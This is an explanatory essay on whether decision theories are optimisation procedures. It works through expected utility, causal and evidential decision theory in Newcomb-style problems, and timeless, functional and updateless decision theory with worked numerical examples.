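# Are Decision Theories Optimisation Procedures?

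## What does it mean to call a decision theory an optimisation procedure?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory's central idea goes back to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli considered whether a merchant should insure a cargo. He averaged what each possible sum of money would be worth to the merchant, rather than the sums themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. The orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, comes down to one maxim, that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where value means value according to the agent.

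A decision theory looks like an instruction to optimise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe most optimisation as a variant of argmax, an operation that takes a set of scored options and returns the option or options with the highest score. They write that decision theory is typically an attempt to compute something of this kind. The rival theories that philosophers now debate, including causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory, usually name a quantity, the maximand, that the agent is to make as large as possible. Such a theory could be a recipe for making a decision, which is a procedure in the ordinary sense, but it could instead be a test that a choice passes or fails, or a description that fits anyone who chooses consistently.

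### A party and a chance of rain

Kim is giving a party tomorrow and has to decide where to hold it: outdoors in the garden, on a covered porch, or indoors. It may rain. Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas devote a chapter of their textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis* to this problem, and the essay *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* works through the same choice with values on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose Kim's values are these:

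| Option | Utility in sun | Utility in rain | Expected utility, 0.3 chance of rain | Expected utility, 0.4 chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Porch | 80 | 40 | 68 | 64 |
| Indoors | 50 | 60 | 53 | 54 |

The three places are Kim's options, the things she can choose. Sun and rain are the possible states of the world, which she cannot choose and is unsure about. Each option has an outcome in each state, such as a party on the porch in the rain, so there are six outcomes. A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states, and an outcome for each option in each state.

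Two sorts of number go with it. Kim's credence in rain is her degree of belief that it will rain, in the form of a probability. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(option) = P(sun) × U(option in sun) + P(rain) × U(option in rain)

With a 0.3 chance of rain, the garden scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, the porch 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, and the living room 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53, so Kim should hold the party in the garden. If the chance of rain is 0.4, the porch scores highest with 64, against 60 for the garden and 54 for the living room. Kim should choose the garden when the chance of rain is below one third, the porch when it is between one third and 0.6, and the living room when it is above 0.6.

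At exactly one third, the garden and the porch tie, and argmax returns both. Boutilier and Poupart (2002), in *CSC 384 Lecture Slides*, define a solution to a decision problem as any option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other, so either place solves Kim's problem. But she has to choose one of them for the party. The selection step, in which the agent takes one option after scoring them all, therefore requires a way to break ties as well as argmax.

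The utilities have to represent more than a ranking. If Kim valued a sunny porch at 95 instead of 80, she would still put the six outcomes in the same order, but at a 0.3 chance of rain the porch would score 78.5 and beat the garden. The distances between the numbers therefore need a meaning, which Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, defined using gambles. On their method, a utility of 80 means that Kim is indifferent between a party on a sunny porch and a lottery that gives her a sunny garden party with probability 0.8 and a rained-out one with probability 0.2. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. If Kim doubled every utility and added ten, the options would still rank in the same order.

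This arithmetic is not hard. *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted* describes it as the only step that needs no "magic", the essay's word for abilities that people use without knowing how they do it. People do need magic to divide tomorrow's endless possibilities into three places and two kinds of weather, and to find the probabilities and utilities.

### What the agent needs before it can maximise

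In the party problem, each plan leads directly to a prospect, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Most decision theories share a general form in which the agent chooses the plan whose prospect scores highest. In symbols, the agent picks a plan *p* from the set of available plans *P* so that *V*(*S*(*p*)) is as large as possible, where *S* maps each plan to its prospect and *V* gives each prospect a numerical score.

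An essay posted in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much recent decision theory first appeared, divides this form into four inputs and sorts the known theories by how they fill in each one. The essay does not present the division as new. James Joyce made part of it explicit in 1999, when he argued that rival decision theories may share a theory of value and differ only over the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts. The philosopher Lara Buchak covers several of the same distinctions in a survey of the field. Most of the four inputs are easy to miss in the party example because the natural way of filling them in is so obvious there.

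The first thing to specify is the set of available plans. The general form uses "plan" where the party problem used "option" because an agent may be choosing more than a single act. If Kim can look at the sky in the morning, she could decide tonight on "outdoors if it is clear, porch if it is cloudy". This is a policy, meaning a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With three places and two possible observations, she has nine policies, and the best of them may do better than any fixed choice of place. Maximising over acts and maximising over policies are different problems, and the instruction to maximise does not determine which one the agent faces or which plans are available.

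Next, the agent needs a supposition rule, which settles what else to treat as different when imagining that it chooses a given option. Kim could ignore this because her choice of venue has no bearing on the weather. But suppose her overall credence in rain is still 0.4, and she has noticed that her moods follow the air pressure, so that it rains 30 per cent of the time when she chooses the garden, 40 per cent when she chooses the porch and 50 per cent when she stays indoors. If she treats her choice as evidence about the weather, the garden scores 70, the porch 64 and the living room 55, so she should choose the garden. If she reasons that her choice cannot affect the weather, she uses 0.4 throughout and should choose the porch. Her utilities and her beliefs about what causes rain are the same in both calculations. Evidential decision theory uses the first calculation and causal decision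 theory the second. Joyce showed that both theories, as their defenders usually state them, are the same expected utility formula with different supposition rules.

The next component is the rule that scores prospects, which is usually expected utility but need not be. An agent who considers only the worst possible outcome compares 0 for the garden, 40 for the porch and 50 for the living room, and so holds the party indoors whatever the forecast, as long as rain and sun are both possible. Buchak's less extreme rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. If that function is the square and the chance of rain is 0.3, the garden scores 0 + 0.49 × 100 = 49, the porch 40 + 0.49 × 40 = 59.6, and the living room 50 + 0.09 × 10 = 50.9. This agent chooses the porch, while an agent who maximises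 expected utility chooses the garden. Both the worst-case agent and Buchak's agent still maximise something, but it isn't expected utility.

The formula covers a single moment of choice, so it has no place for the last input, a rule relating earlier to later choices. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, gives a simple case. Someone would like to go to a bar and not drink, but knows that once there he will prefer to drink. A naive agent goes, solves the problem afresh at the bar, and drinks. A sophisticated agent predicts this and stays at home, although he would have preferred to go and stay sober. A resolute agent goes and sticks to the plan. Updateless agents instead choose a whole policy ex ante, from the standpoint before any observation. Each of these agents can maximise without error at the moment of choosing and still act differently from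 the others.

The LessWrong essay treats these four as a core to which some theories must add other parts, such as a rule for how beliefs change with evidence, or a test of whether an option still looks best once the agent supposes it will choose that option. But if any of the four is missing, "choose the plan whose prospect scores highest" can fail to recommend anything.

### Three claims about maximising

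Even when an agent has all the inputs, writers on decision theory disagree about what the maximising is for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theory is about what criteria an agent's preferences and related attitudes should satisfy. *Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the study of "principles and algorithms for making correct decisions", and an algorithm is much more than a criterion. In a remark reproduced in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the researcher Paul Christiano attributes much of the difference between academic decision theorists and LessWrong writers to a disagreement about "what is the project of decision theory?"

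Calling a decision theory an optimisation procedure can mean at least three things, and it might be true in some of these senses but not in others.

The criterion claim is that an option is rational if and only if it maximises the stated quantity. This sets a standard for choices but doesn't specify how anyone should arrive at them. If Kim picks the venue by rolling a die, and the roll selects the garden on a day with a 0.3 chance of rain, she has still chosen the option that meets the criterion.

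The representation claim is that anyone who chooses consistently can be described as maximising something, whatever goes on in their head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, numbers can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options, with higher numbers for preferred options, if and only if the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if she likes *B* at least as much as *A*, and *C* at least as much as *B*, then she likes *C* at least as much as *A*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern added further conditions on preferences between lotteries, and an agent who meets them all ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, whether or not she calculates it. Suppose Kim's aunt has always preferred porches to gardens and gardens to living rooms, purely from habit. An economist can assign these the numbers 3, 2 and 1 and truly describe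 her as maximising them. She has calculated nothing, and the description gives no reason to think her habit is wise.

The procedure claim is that agents do, or should, decide by computing the quantity for each option and taking the highest. Decision analysis, the applied branch of the field, comes closest to this claim. Howard and Abbas offer a decision procedure for "virtually every decision that you face" and urge readers to trust its tools over their intuition about uncertainty. But they do not require a calculation every time. They write that the right amount of analysis ranges from virtually none to extensive computer modelling, and that a person can often decide using the concepts alone. They also judge a decision only by the quality of the thought behind it, so they would count Kim's die roll as a bad decision, whereas the criterion claim counts her choice as correct because the option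 had the highest expected utility.

So one can accept one of these claims and reject another, though not everyone thinks the first is tenable without something like the third. Bermúdez distinguishes three uses of decision theory, which are to guide an agent's deliberation, to assess whether someone has chosen rationally, and to explain and predict what people do. He argues that assessment depends on guidance. In his view, agents ought to bring their judgements of probability and value into line with the axioms only because they deliberate from those judgements, so a theory that could not guide deliberation would have no authority to assess it.

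Buchak is not persuaded, because when we assess a choice we also assess how the agent set up the problem, including whether she identified all the available acts. On Bermúdez's own account, the agent cannot use decision theory to deliberate about the setup. So the authority to assess must come from somewhere other than the theory's role in deliberation. Buchak finds it more plausible that a theory can provide the criterion for rational choice without also being a useful procedure for deciding how to act.

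She leaves another way to keep the two together, which is to assess only what an agent does with the facts available to her and treat a badly framed problem as a different kind of failing. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.4 and Kim never thinks of the porch. She compares 60 with 54 and sets the tables out in the garden. On this narrower view, she has made no mistake by the standards of decision theory, even though the porch was worth 64.

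## What do causal and evidential decision theory maximise?

Causal and evidential decision theory differ in their supposition rules, and an agent needs such a rule even for everyday choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. He has ignored the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. To avoid this mistake, he needs the probability that he will pass *if* he studies, and that "if" has a different meaning in each theory.

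### The value of an act as news

Evidential decision theory reads it as a conditional probability. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its standard form, defined the value of an act *A* as

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states *S*, and U(A and S) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *A* in state *S*. P(S | A) is her credence in *S* given that she does *A*, which equals her credence that *A* and *S* are both true divided by her credence in *A*. This is how choosing the garden lowered Kim's credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.3 when her moods followed the air pressure.

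In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce calls this quantity the news value of an act *A*. It measures how much the agent would welcome learning that she was going to do *A*. She need not believe that *A* would cause any of the good results it is evidence for.

The best-known test of this idea is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Suppose Kim has two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take that box alone. Kim is 99 per cent sure that the forecast was right, whichever option she takes, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. For simplicity,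 assume her utility equals the number of dollars she gets.

If Kim takes only the opaque box, her credence that it is full is 0.99. If she takes both, it is 0.01. The evidential values are therefore:

V(opaque box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under evidential decision theory, Kim should not take the $1,000. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance for this to hold. With these prizes, the two options have equal expected value at an accuracy of 50.05 per cent.

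### The value of an act as a cause

A causal decision theorist objects that the million is either in the box or not, and Kim's choice makes no difference to which. Both options should therefore use the same credence that the opaque box is full. If that credence is *q*, the causal values are:

U(opaque box only) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

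Taking both boxes scores 1,000 higher whatever *q* is, so Kim doesn't need to know how large the maximand is to maximise it. In some other problems, though, the best option changes with the agent's expectations about her own choice. A simpler argument from dominance agrees with the calculation, since taking both boxes leaves Kim $1,000 better off whether the opaque box is full or empty.

A general formula for these numbers is harder to write down. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *A*, then *S* would be the case". The probability that the box would be full if Kim were to take it alone is then the probability that it is full. But chance events pose a problem for this suggestion. It may not be true that a coin would land heads if Kim were to toss it, nor that it would land tails if she were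 to toss it, and then the probabilities of the two conditionals do not add up to one.

David Lewis avoided this in 1981 by putting the causal information into the states themselves:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does now. P(K) is her credence in that hypothesis, which is the same for every act. V(A and K) is the value to her of doing *A* if the hypothesis is true. Kim has two hypotheses. On the first, she gets $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the second, she gets nothing by taking only the opaque box and $1,000 by taking both. With credences *q* and 1 − *q* in these hypotheses, Lewis's formula gives the causal values above.

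The states in this formula have to be causal hypotheses. Suppose Kim divides the possibilities into "the forecast was right" and "the forecast was wrong". Her credence that it was right is 0.99 whichever option she takes, so she can use the same probabilities for both, as the causal theorist recommends. Taking the opaque box alone then scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both scores 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. This is the evidential answer, even though the formula contains no conditional probabilities. But whether the forecast was right depends on what she does now, so these states are not the causal hypotheses that Lewis's formula requires.

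Jeffrey's formula gives 990,000 and 11,000 on both descriptions. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks this kind of invariance is essential, since people have to choose without first describing the world in every relevant detail. He accepts the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem but considers it a defect that the usual causal formulas work only for certain ways of dividing up the states.

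### Conditioning and intervening

A more recent version of causal decision theory uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, Kim's disposition influences both her choice and the forecast, the forecast determines what is in the opaque box, and her choice and the box's contents together determine her winnings. She calculates an option's evidential value by treating her choice as evidence about her disposition, and therefore about the forecast and the contents of the box. She calculates its causal value by removing the arrow into her choice, setting the choice to that option, and leaving everything upstream unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(A).

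Everitt and colleagues set out the difference in a form that makes it easy to see. Let *s* be a hidden state that may affect both the agent's act and the outcome, like Kim's disposition or the contents of the box. Then:

P(outcome | A) = Σ P(outcome | s, A) × P(s | A)

P(outcome | do(A)) = Σ P(outcome | s, A) × P(s)

Unlike the causal agent, the evidential agent lets her act change her credence in the hidden state. The two are otherwise the same, and both then use argmax to select the best act.

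An agent would need different data to estimate each quantity. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that she could estimate evidential values by recording what similar agents chose and received when they faced the same problem. For causal values, she would need something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the choices. The predictor must also be unable to foresee the assignments, or the trial would reproduce the correlation it was meant to remove.

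Even a full set of probabilities for acts and observations may not determine an act's causal value. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can share all of these probabilities but differ in which uncertainty they assign to the hidden state and which to chance in the environment. Evidential values are the same in both models, but causal values can differ. Calculating causal values therefore requires deciding how to divide the uncertainty, and Everitt and colleagues describe the general principle for doing so as an open question. The various causal formulas usually recommend the same acts when their background assumptions hold, but Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, thinks it is still open whether the formal accounts of causal supposition are all equivalent. "Maximise causal expected utility" is therefore not fully precise until someone chooses a formula and a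 causal model.

### The smoking lesion

Many people find the evidential answer attractive in Newcomb's problem, but the same reasoning looks foolish in another standard thought experiment, the smoking lesion. In it, a gene (or in some versions a lesion) makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking knows all this and has to decide whether to smoke.

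On the naive evidential calculation, she should abstain. Smokers are more likely to have the gene, so smoking would be bad news about her health, and she cares much more about avoiding cancer than about the pleasure of a cigarette. On the causal calculation, she should smoke. She already has the gene or lacks it, and in either case smoking gives her some pleasure without harming her health. If she abstained, she would lose that pleasure and gain only more comforting evidence about her health.

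Everitt and colleagues replace the gene with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats, because we now know that smoking causes cancer. In their example, half of all people are infected, and 80 per cent of infected people pet a kitten when they get the chance, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Petting is worth 1 and infection −10. The evidential value is −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, while the causal value is −4 for petting and −5 for not petting.

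Ellery Eells (1982) defended evidential decision theory against cases like these by arguing that the gene would affect the agent's choice through something she could notice, such as a craving for a cigarette. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so evidential decision theory also permits her to smoke. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes this as an instance of a general strategy of holding fixed whatever accounts for a misleading correlation before calculating evidential value. The strategy succeeds if the agent can detect the craving or something else equally informative about the gene. It also makes the maximand depend heavily on what she has noticed about herself before calculating.

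Vassend thinks the counterexamples to the two theories have led to a stalemate, and tries a different kind of case. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing computers. It seems reasonable to think that leaving it alone will make no difference to how well it works and that tinkering will make it worse. A causal theorist can accept both claims, but an evidential theorist can't, because your overall credence that the computer will work is an average of your credences given each thing you might do. If your credence given tinkering is below that average, your credence given leaving the computer alone must be above it. Evidential decision theory still correctly recommends leaving the computer alone, but Vassend objects that it cannot represent the natural reason for doing so.

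### One formula and two ways of supposing

The formula that Joyce showed the two theories to share leaves the meaning of "if" blank:

V(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × U(A and S)

P(S ‖ A) is the agent's credence in *S* when she supposes that she does *A*. The formula does not specify how she supposes this. If she adds "I do *A*" to what she believes, the formula becomes Jeffrey's. If she instead imagines a situation where she does *A* but as little else as possible differs from the actual one, it becomes a causal formula.

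Fusco has a good example of how the two kinds of supposing can change your credence in opposite directions, even when the fact supposed is the same. If you learn that you own a Rolex, you should become more confident that you are rich, because mostly rich people buy them. But if you imagine buying one, you should be less confident that you would be rich afterwards, because a Rolex costs a lot of money.

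The shared formula also removed a technical argument for evidential decision theory. Philosophers often justify a version of expected utility with a representation theorem, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern proved for lotteries. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved an elegant theorem for Jeffrey's theory. Causal decision theorists also had theorems, but Joyce thought none of them fully acceptable. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the same book, Joyce (1999) proved a theorem about probability and preference under a supposition. With some qualifications, the theorem can support either theory, and he concluded that there was no longer a purely formal reason to prefer one to the other.

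So two people could give Kim opposite advice about the boxes even if they agreed that she should maximise expected utility and agreed on every fact in the problem, including the facts about the predictor and the causes of what is in the box. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, because each option is best according to one of the two quantities, and the instruction to maximise does not specify which quantity to use.

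Any argument that might settle the matter has to come from elsewhere. Dominance is one argument for taking both boxes, and Kment gives another in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. If Kim knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever it contained, and it seems sensible for her to do what she knows she would do with better information. Defenders of the evidential answer often point out that people who take one box tend to leave richer. A bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows that intuitions about cases do not all favour one side either.

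In Ahmed's bet, Kim must either raise her arm or keep it down. She is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. The payoffs depend on whether they determined that she would keep her arm down:

| Option | They determined that her arm stays down | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Kim can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in each column, so according to standard causal decision theory she should raise it. But she is certain that if she raises it, it was not determined to stay down, and she will lose $1. If she keeps it down, she will win $1. According to evidential decision theory she should keep it down, and both Ahmed and Kment think this is correct.

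Kment wants to keep the argument for taking both boxes without accepting the causal answer to this bet. He proposes that an agent should use evidential values on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, use causal values on the opposite assumption, and average the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. This gives her another quantity to maximise, based on another way of supposing that she performs an act. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, argues that some of the supposed problems for causal decision theory in cases of foreknowledge are really problems for our theories of what would happen if things were different. Both philosophers keep maximisation and look for the fault in the suppositions used to calculate what is maximised.

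### Evidential value over a sequence of choices

Evidential value needs further specification when an agent makes several choices in sequence. Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents who act, observe what happens, and act again, and they found two natural ways to do this for evidential decision theory. An action-evidential agent treats only her next act as evidence about what she will observe next. A policy-evidential agent treats her whole plan for the future as evidence, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. The two calculations are identical for a single choice.

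Suppose Kim can look inside the opaque box before she chooses. The predictor is still 99 per cent accurate, her initial credence that the box is full is one half, and the decision to look is not itself evidence about what is inside. Everitt and colleagues calculated the following values for four of her policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take the opaque box only | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
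| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take the opaque box only | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The two evidential calculations give different values in the first row. Deciding to look gives an action-evidential agent no evidence about the contents, so she expects to find the million half the time, and the policy is worth 500,000. A policy-evidential agent also takes into account that she is going to take only the opaque box. That makes it 99 per cent likely that the box is full, so the policy is worth 990,000. If Kim has to look, the action-evidential calculation favours taking both boxes by a small margin, and the policy-evidential calculation favours taking only the opaque box by a very large one.

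Neither agent looks. Everitt and colleagues also require each step of a policy to be the best one when the agent reaches it. If Kim looks and sees the million, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 under both methods and taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000, so she would abandon a plan to leave the $1,000. For the policy-evidential agent, two policies tie for the highest value at 990,000, and this requirement eliminates one of them.

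The two agents act differently in a sequential version of the parasite example. Kim can have a doctor remove any parasite, at a loss of 4 units of utility. If she stays away, she may meet a kitten, which she plans not to pet. The action-evidential value of staying away is about −4.3, so she should see the doctor, while the policy-evidential value is about −3.5, so she should not. But this disagreement depends on an artificial feature of the model. Even if Kim meets no kitten, she takes a dummy second action. The model assigns this action a probability of one half, which reduces the weight of the cases in which she is ill and meets no kitten. Without the dummy action, the policy-evidential value falls to about −5.1 and both agents see the doctor. The boxes are therefore a clearer example of how the two evidential quantities differ.

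Causal decision theory does not divide this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that fixing the agent's later acts by intervention does not change what she should expect to observe next, because an intervention gives her no evidence about its causes. A causal agent who makes choices in sequence can still end up doing something she would otherwise refuse to do. Suppose that before the prediction, Kim can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Signing causes the predictor to expect her to take one box, and the fine makes taking one box her better choice later. The causal value of signing is 700,000, against 501,000 for refusing and taking both boxes, so she signs. An evidential agent of either kind refuses to sign, because she already expects to take only the opaque box and values doing so at 990,000.

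## What do timeless, functional and updateless decision theory maximise?

A causal agent may know in advance that she will later make a choice she would pay to prevent. This is why Kim would pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her for taking both boxes. She could keep that money if she were someone who takes one box without a contract. Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory are all meant to achieve this result by changing what the agent takes herself to be choosing. She chooses the output of a computation or a whole policy, rather than a physical act, and asks what would follow from that choice.

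The theories were developed mostly on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The philosophers David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham had defended similar ideas about plans and commitments.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, set out timeless decision theory in 2010. On this theory, a decision is the result of an abstract computation that the agent happens to be running. Other things may run the same computation, and a good predictor may contain a model of it. The agent therefore supposes that the computation has a certain output, and lets everything that depends on that output change with it:

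V(a) = Σ P(outcome ‖ this computation outputs *a*) × U(outcome)

Functional decision theory is the successor to this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, say that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would yield the best outcome. If *F* is her decision function and *x* is what she observes, the maximand is

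V(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(F(x) = a)) × U(outcome)

The do( ) here resembles Pearl's operation, except that the agent performs it on a mathematical fact instead of a physical event. The two theories also treat observations differently. On the usual reading, a timeless agent first updates her credences on what she has seen, while a functional agent scores each output with the credences she had before the observation.

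Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Anyone who supposes that the sum is different has to suppose that both calculators would show the different answer.

Suppose Kim and a psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. A functional agent reasons that the same function is running in both rooms, so she compares only two outcomes, $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each, and cooperates. An evidential agent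 also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too.

Functional and naive evidential decision theory give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning, so when the functional agent supposes that her function outputs "smoke", her chance of cancer stays the same, and she smokes. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because there the supposition changes the prediction. To show that the two problems differ, Yudkowsky imagined giving a causal agent the chance to make two binding promises. She would promise to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to promise not to smoke, even before the cancer developed, because that promise would not lower her chance of cancer.

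### Updateless choice and the counterfactual mugging

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) had meanwhile proposed a theory in which the agent never updates its credences. The agent is a program *S* that takes an input *X*, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output *Y*. The world is also a program, or one of several programs that the agent cares about, and *S* runs somewhere inside it. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each combination *E* of ways those programs might run.

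In the original version of the theory, UDT1, the agent scores each possible output for the input it has received:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Dai calls the function *M* the agent's "mathematical intuition". It gives the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent returned *Y* on input *X*. The agent then returns the output with the highest score.

The input only identifies which of the agent's outputs is in question. It never changes the agent's credences about which world it is in. The agent can still learn in the ordinary sense. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. To get the best average score over every possible order of the balls, it should give red a probability of one half at the start, and four ninths once a red ball has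 come out. An agent who updated by Bayes' rule would give the same probabilities.

The counterfactual mugging is a case in which the two kinds of agent act differently. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Kim for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it has predicted that she would have paid on tails. Kim knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money. (Dai has the coin the other way round.) If the predictor never makes mistakes, her two policies have these values:

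| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But Kim has already seen tails, so paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Causal and evidential agents therefore refuse, as does a timeless agent who has updated on tails. An updateless agent pays because it still counts the heads case at half weight. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, since paying has the higher ex ante value whenever it raises the probability of the prize on heads by more than one percentage point.

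Neither agent has miscalculated. The 4,950 is the value of a policy, averaged over both ways the coin could have landed, including the one that didn't happen. It is not a forecast of what Kim will receive, since she knows she will receive nothing. People who think she should refuse can accept every number in the table and deny that she should still act on this average.

### Why Dai moved from outputs to mappings

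UDT1 optimises one output at a time, and in 2010 Dai found that this can fail. Suppose someone copies Kim, then gives one Kim the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each sees her own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

The copy who sees 1 scores A and B for the input "1" according to what she expects from the input "2". The rules favour neither letter. If *M* gives each letter a probability of one half, A and B are both worth $5 to her, and the copy who sees 2 faces the same tie. If both settle ties by taking the first letter in the alphabet, both choose A and win nothing, which is the worst possible result even though each chose an output with the highest score. The same happens if *M* makes it certain that the two outputs match, since both letters then score zero and the tie remains.

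Dai's remedy was to score complete input-output mappings. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised algorithm, UDT1.1, as a calculation that starts before the agent looks at its input:

1. Take every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing.
2. Score each one by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent implemented *f*.
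3. Fix the mapping *f*\* with the highest score.
4. On receiving the input *X*, return *f*\*(*X*).

In the game of two copies there are four mappings:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for first place, but both copies run the same calculation and break the tie before they use their numbers. If their rule is to take the tied mapping listed first, both adopt "A on 1, B on 2", and they give different answers. The agent still needs a selection step, but it now selects a complete mapping, so the copies can no longer break the tie in incompatible ways.

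McAllister notes that if the agent remembers *f*\*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. It can respond to an observation by looking up the answer. But the number of mappings grows very quickly with the number of possible observations. With three acts and two possible observations, Kim had nine policies, and with ten possible observations she would have 59,049. For simplicity, Dai describes his own algorithm as a brute-force search, but he expects a real agent would want something cleverer.

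### What the mathematical intuition has to supply

All the difficulty of supposing that the agent chooses a particular mapping now lies in *M*. For each mapping, *M* must assign a probability to every combination of ways the programs could run, and these probabilities must add up to one. The agent's choice settles the behaviour of programs that call the agent, but it can also settle the behaviour of programs that don't. For example, a program written quite differently may always return the same answer as the agent, or only the first digit of that answer. *M* has to reflect these connections without containing every logical consequence of its own code.

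Dai does not say how *M* would do it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that the agent has such a subroutine, and describes uncertainty about logic and mathematics as an open problem. It treats expected utility as a placeholder until someone solves that problem. A second open problem for Dai is how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. McAllister adds that the formalism does not specify how much of the programs' source code *M* can read. Later writers have tried replacing *M* with a search for proofs.

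Functional decision theory has the same gap. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose that Kim's function in fact outputs "both boxes". To evaluate the alternative, she has to suppose that it outputs "one box", which is mathematically impossible. Mathematicians also suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. By that standard, if the function had output "one box", the opaque box would be both full and empty. Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. If she supposes that her function gives a different answer in one problem, it is unclear whether she may assume that its answers in other problems stay the same.

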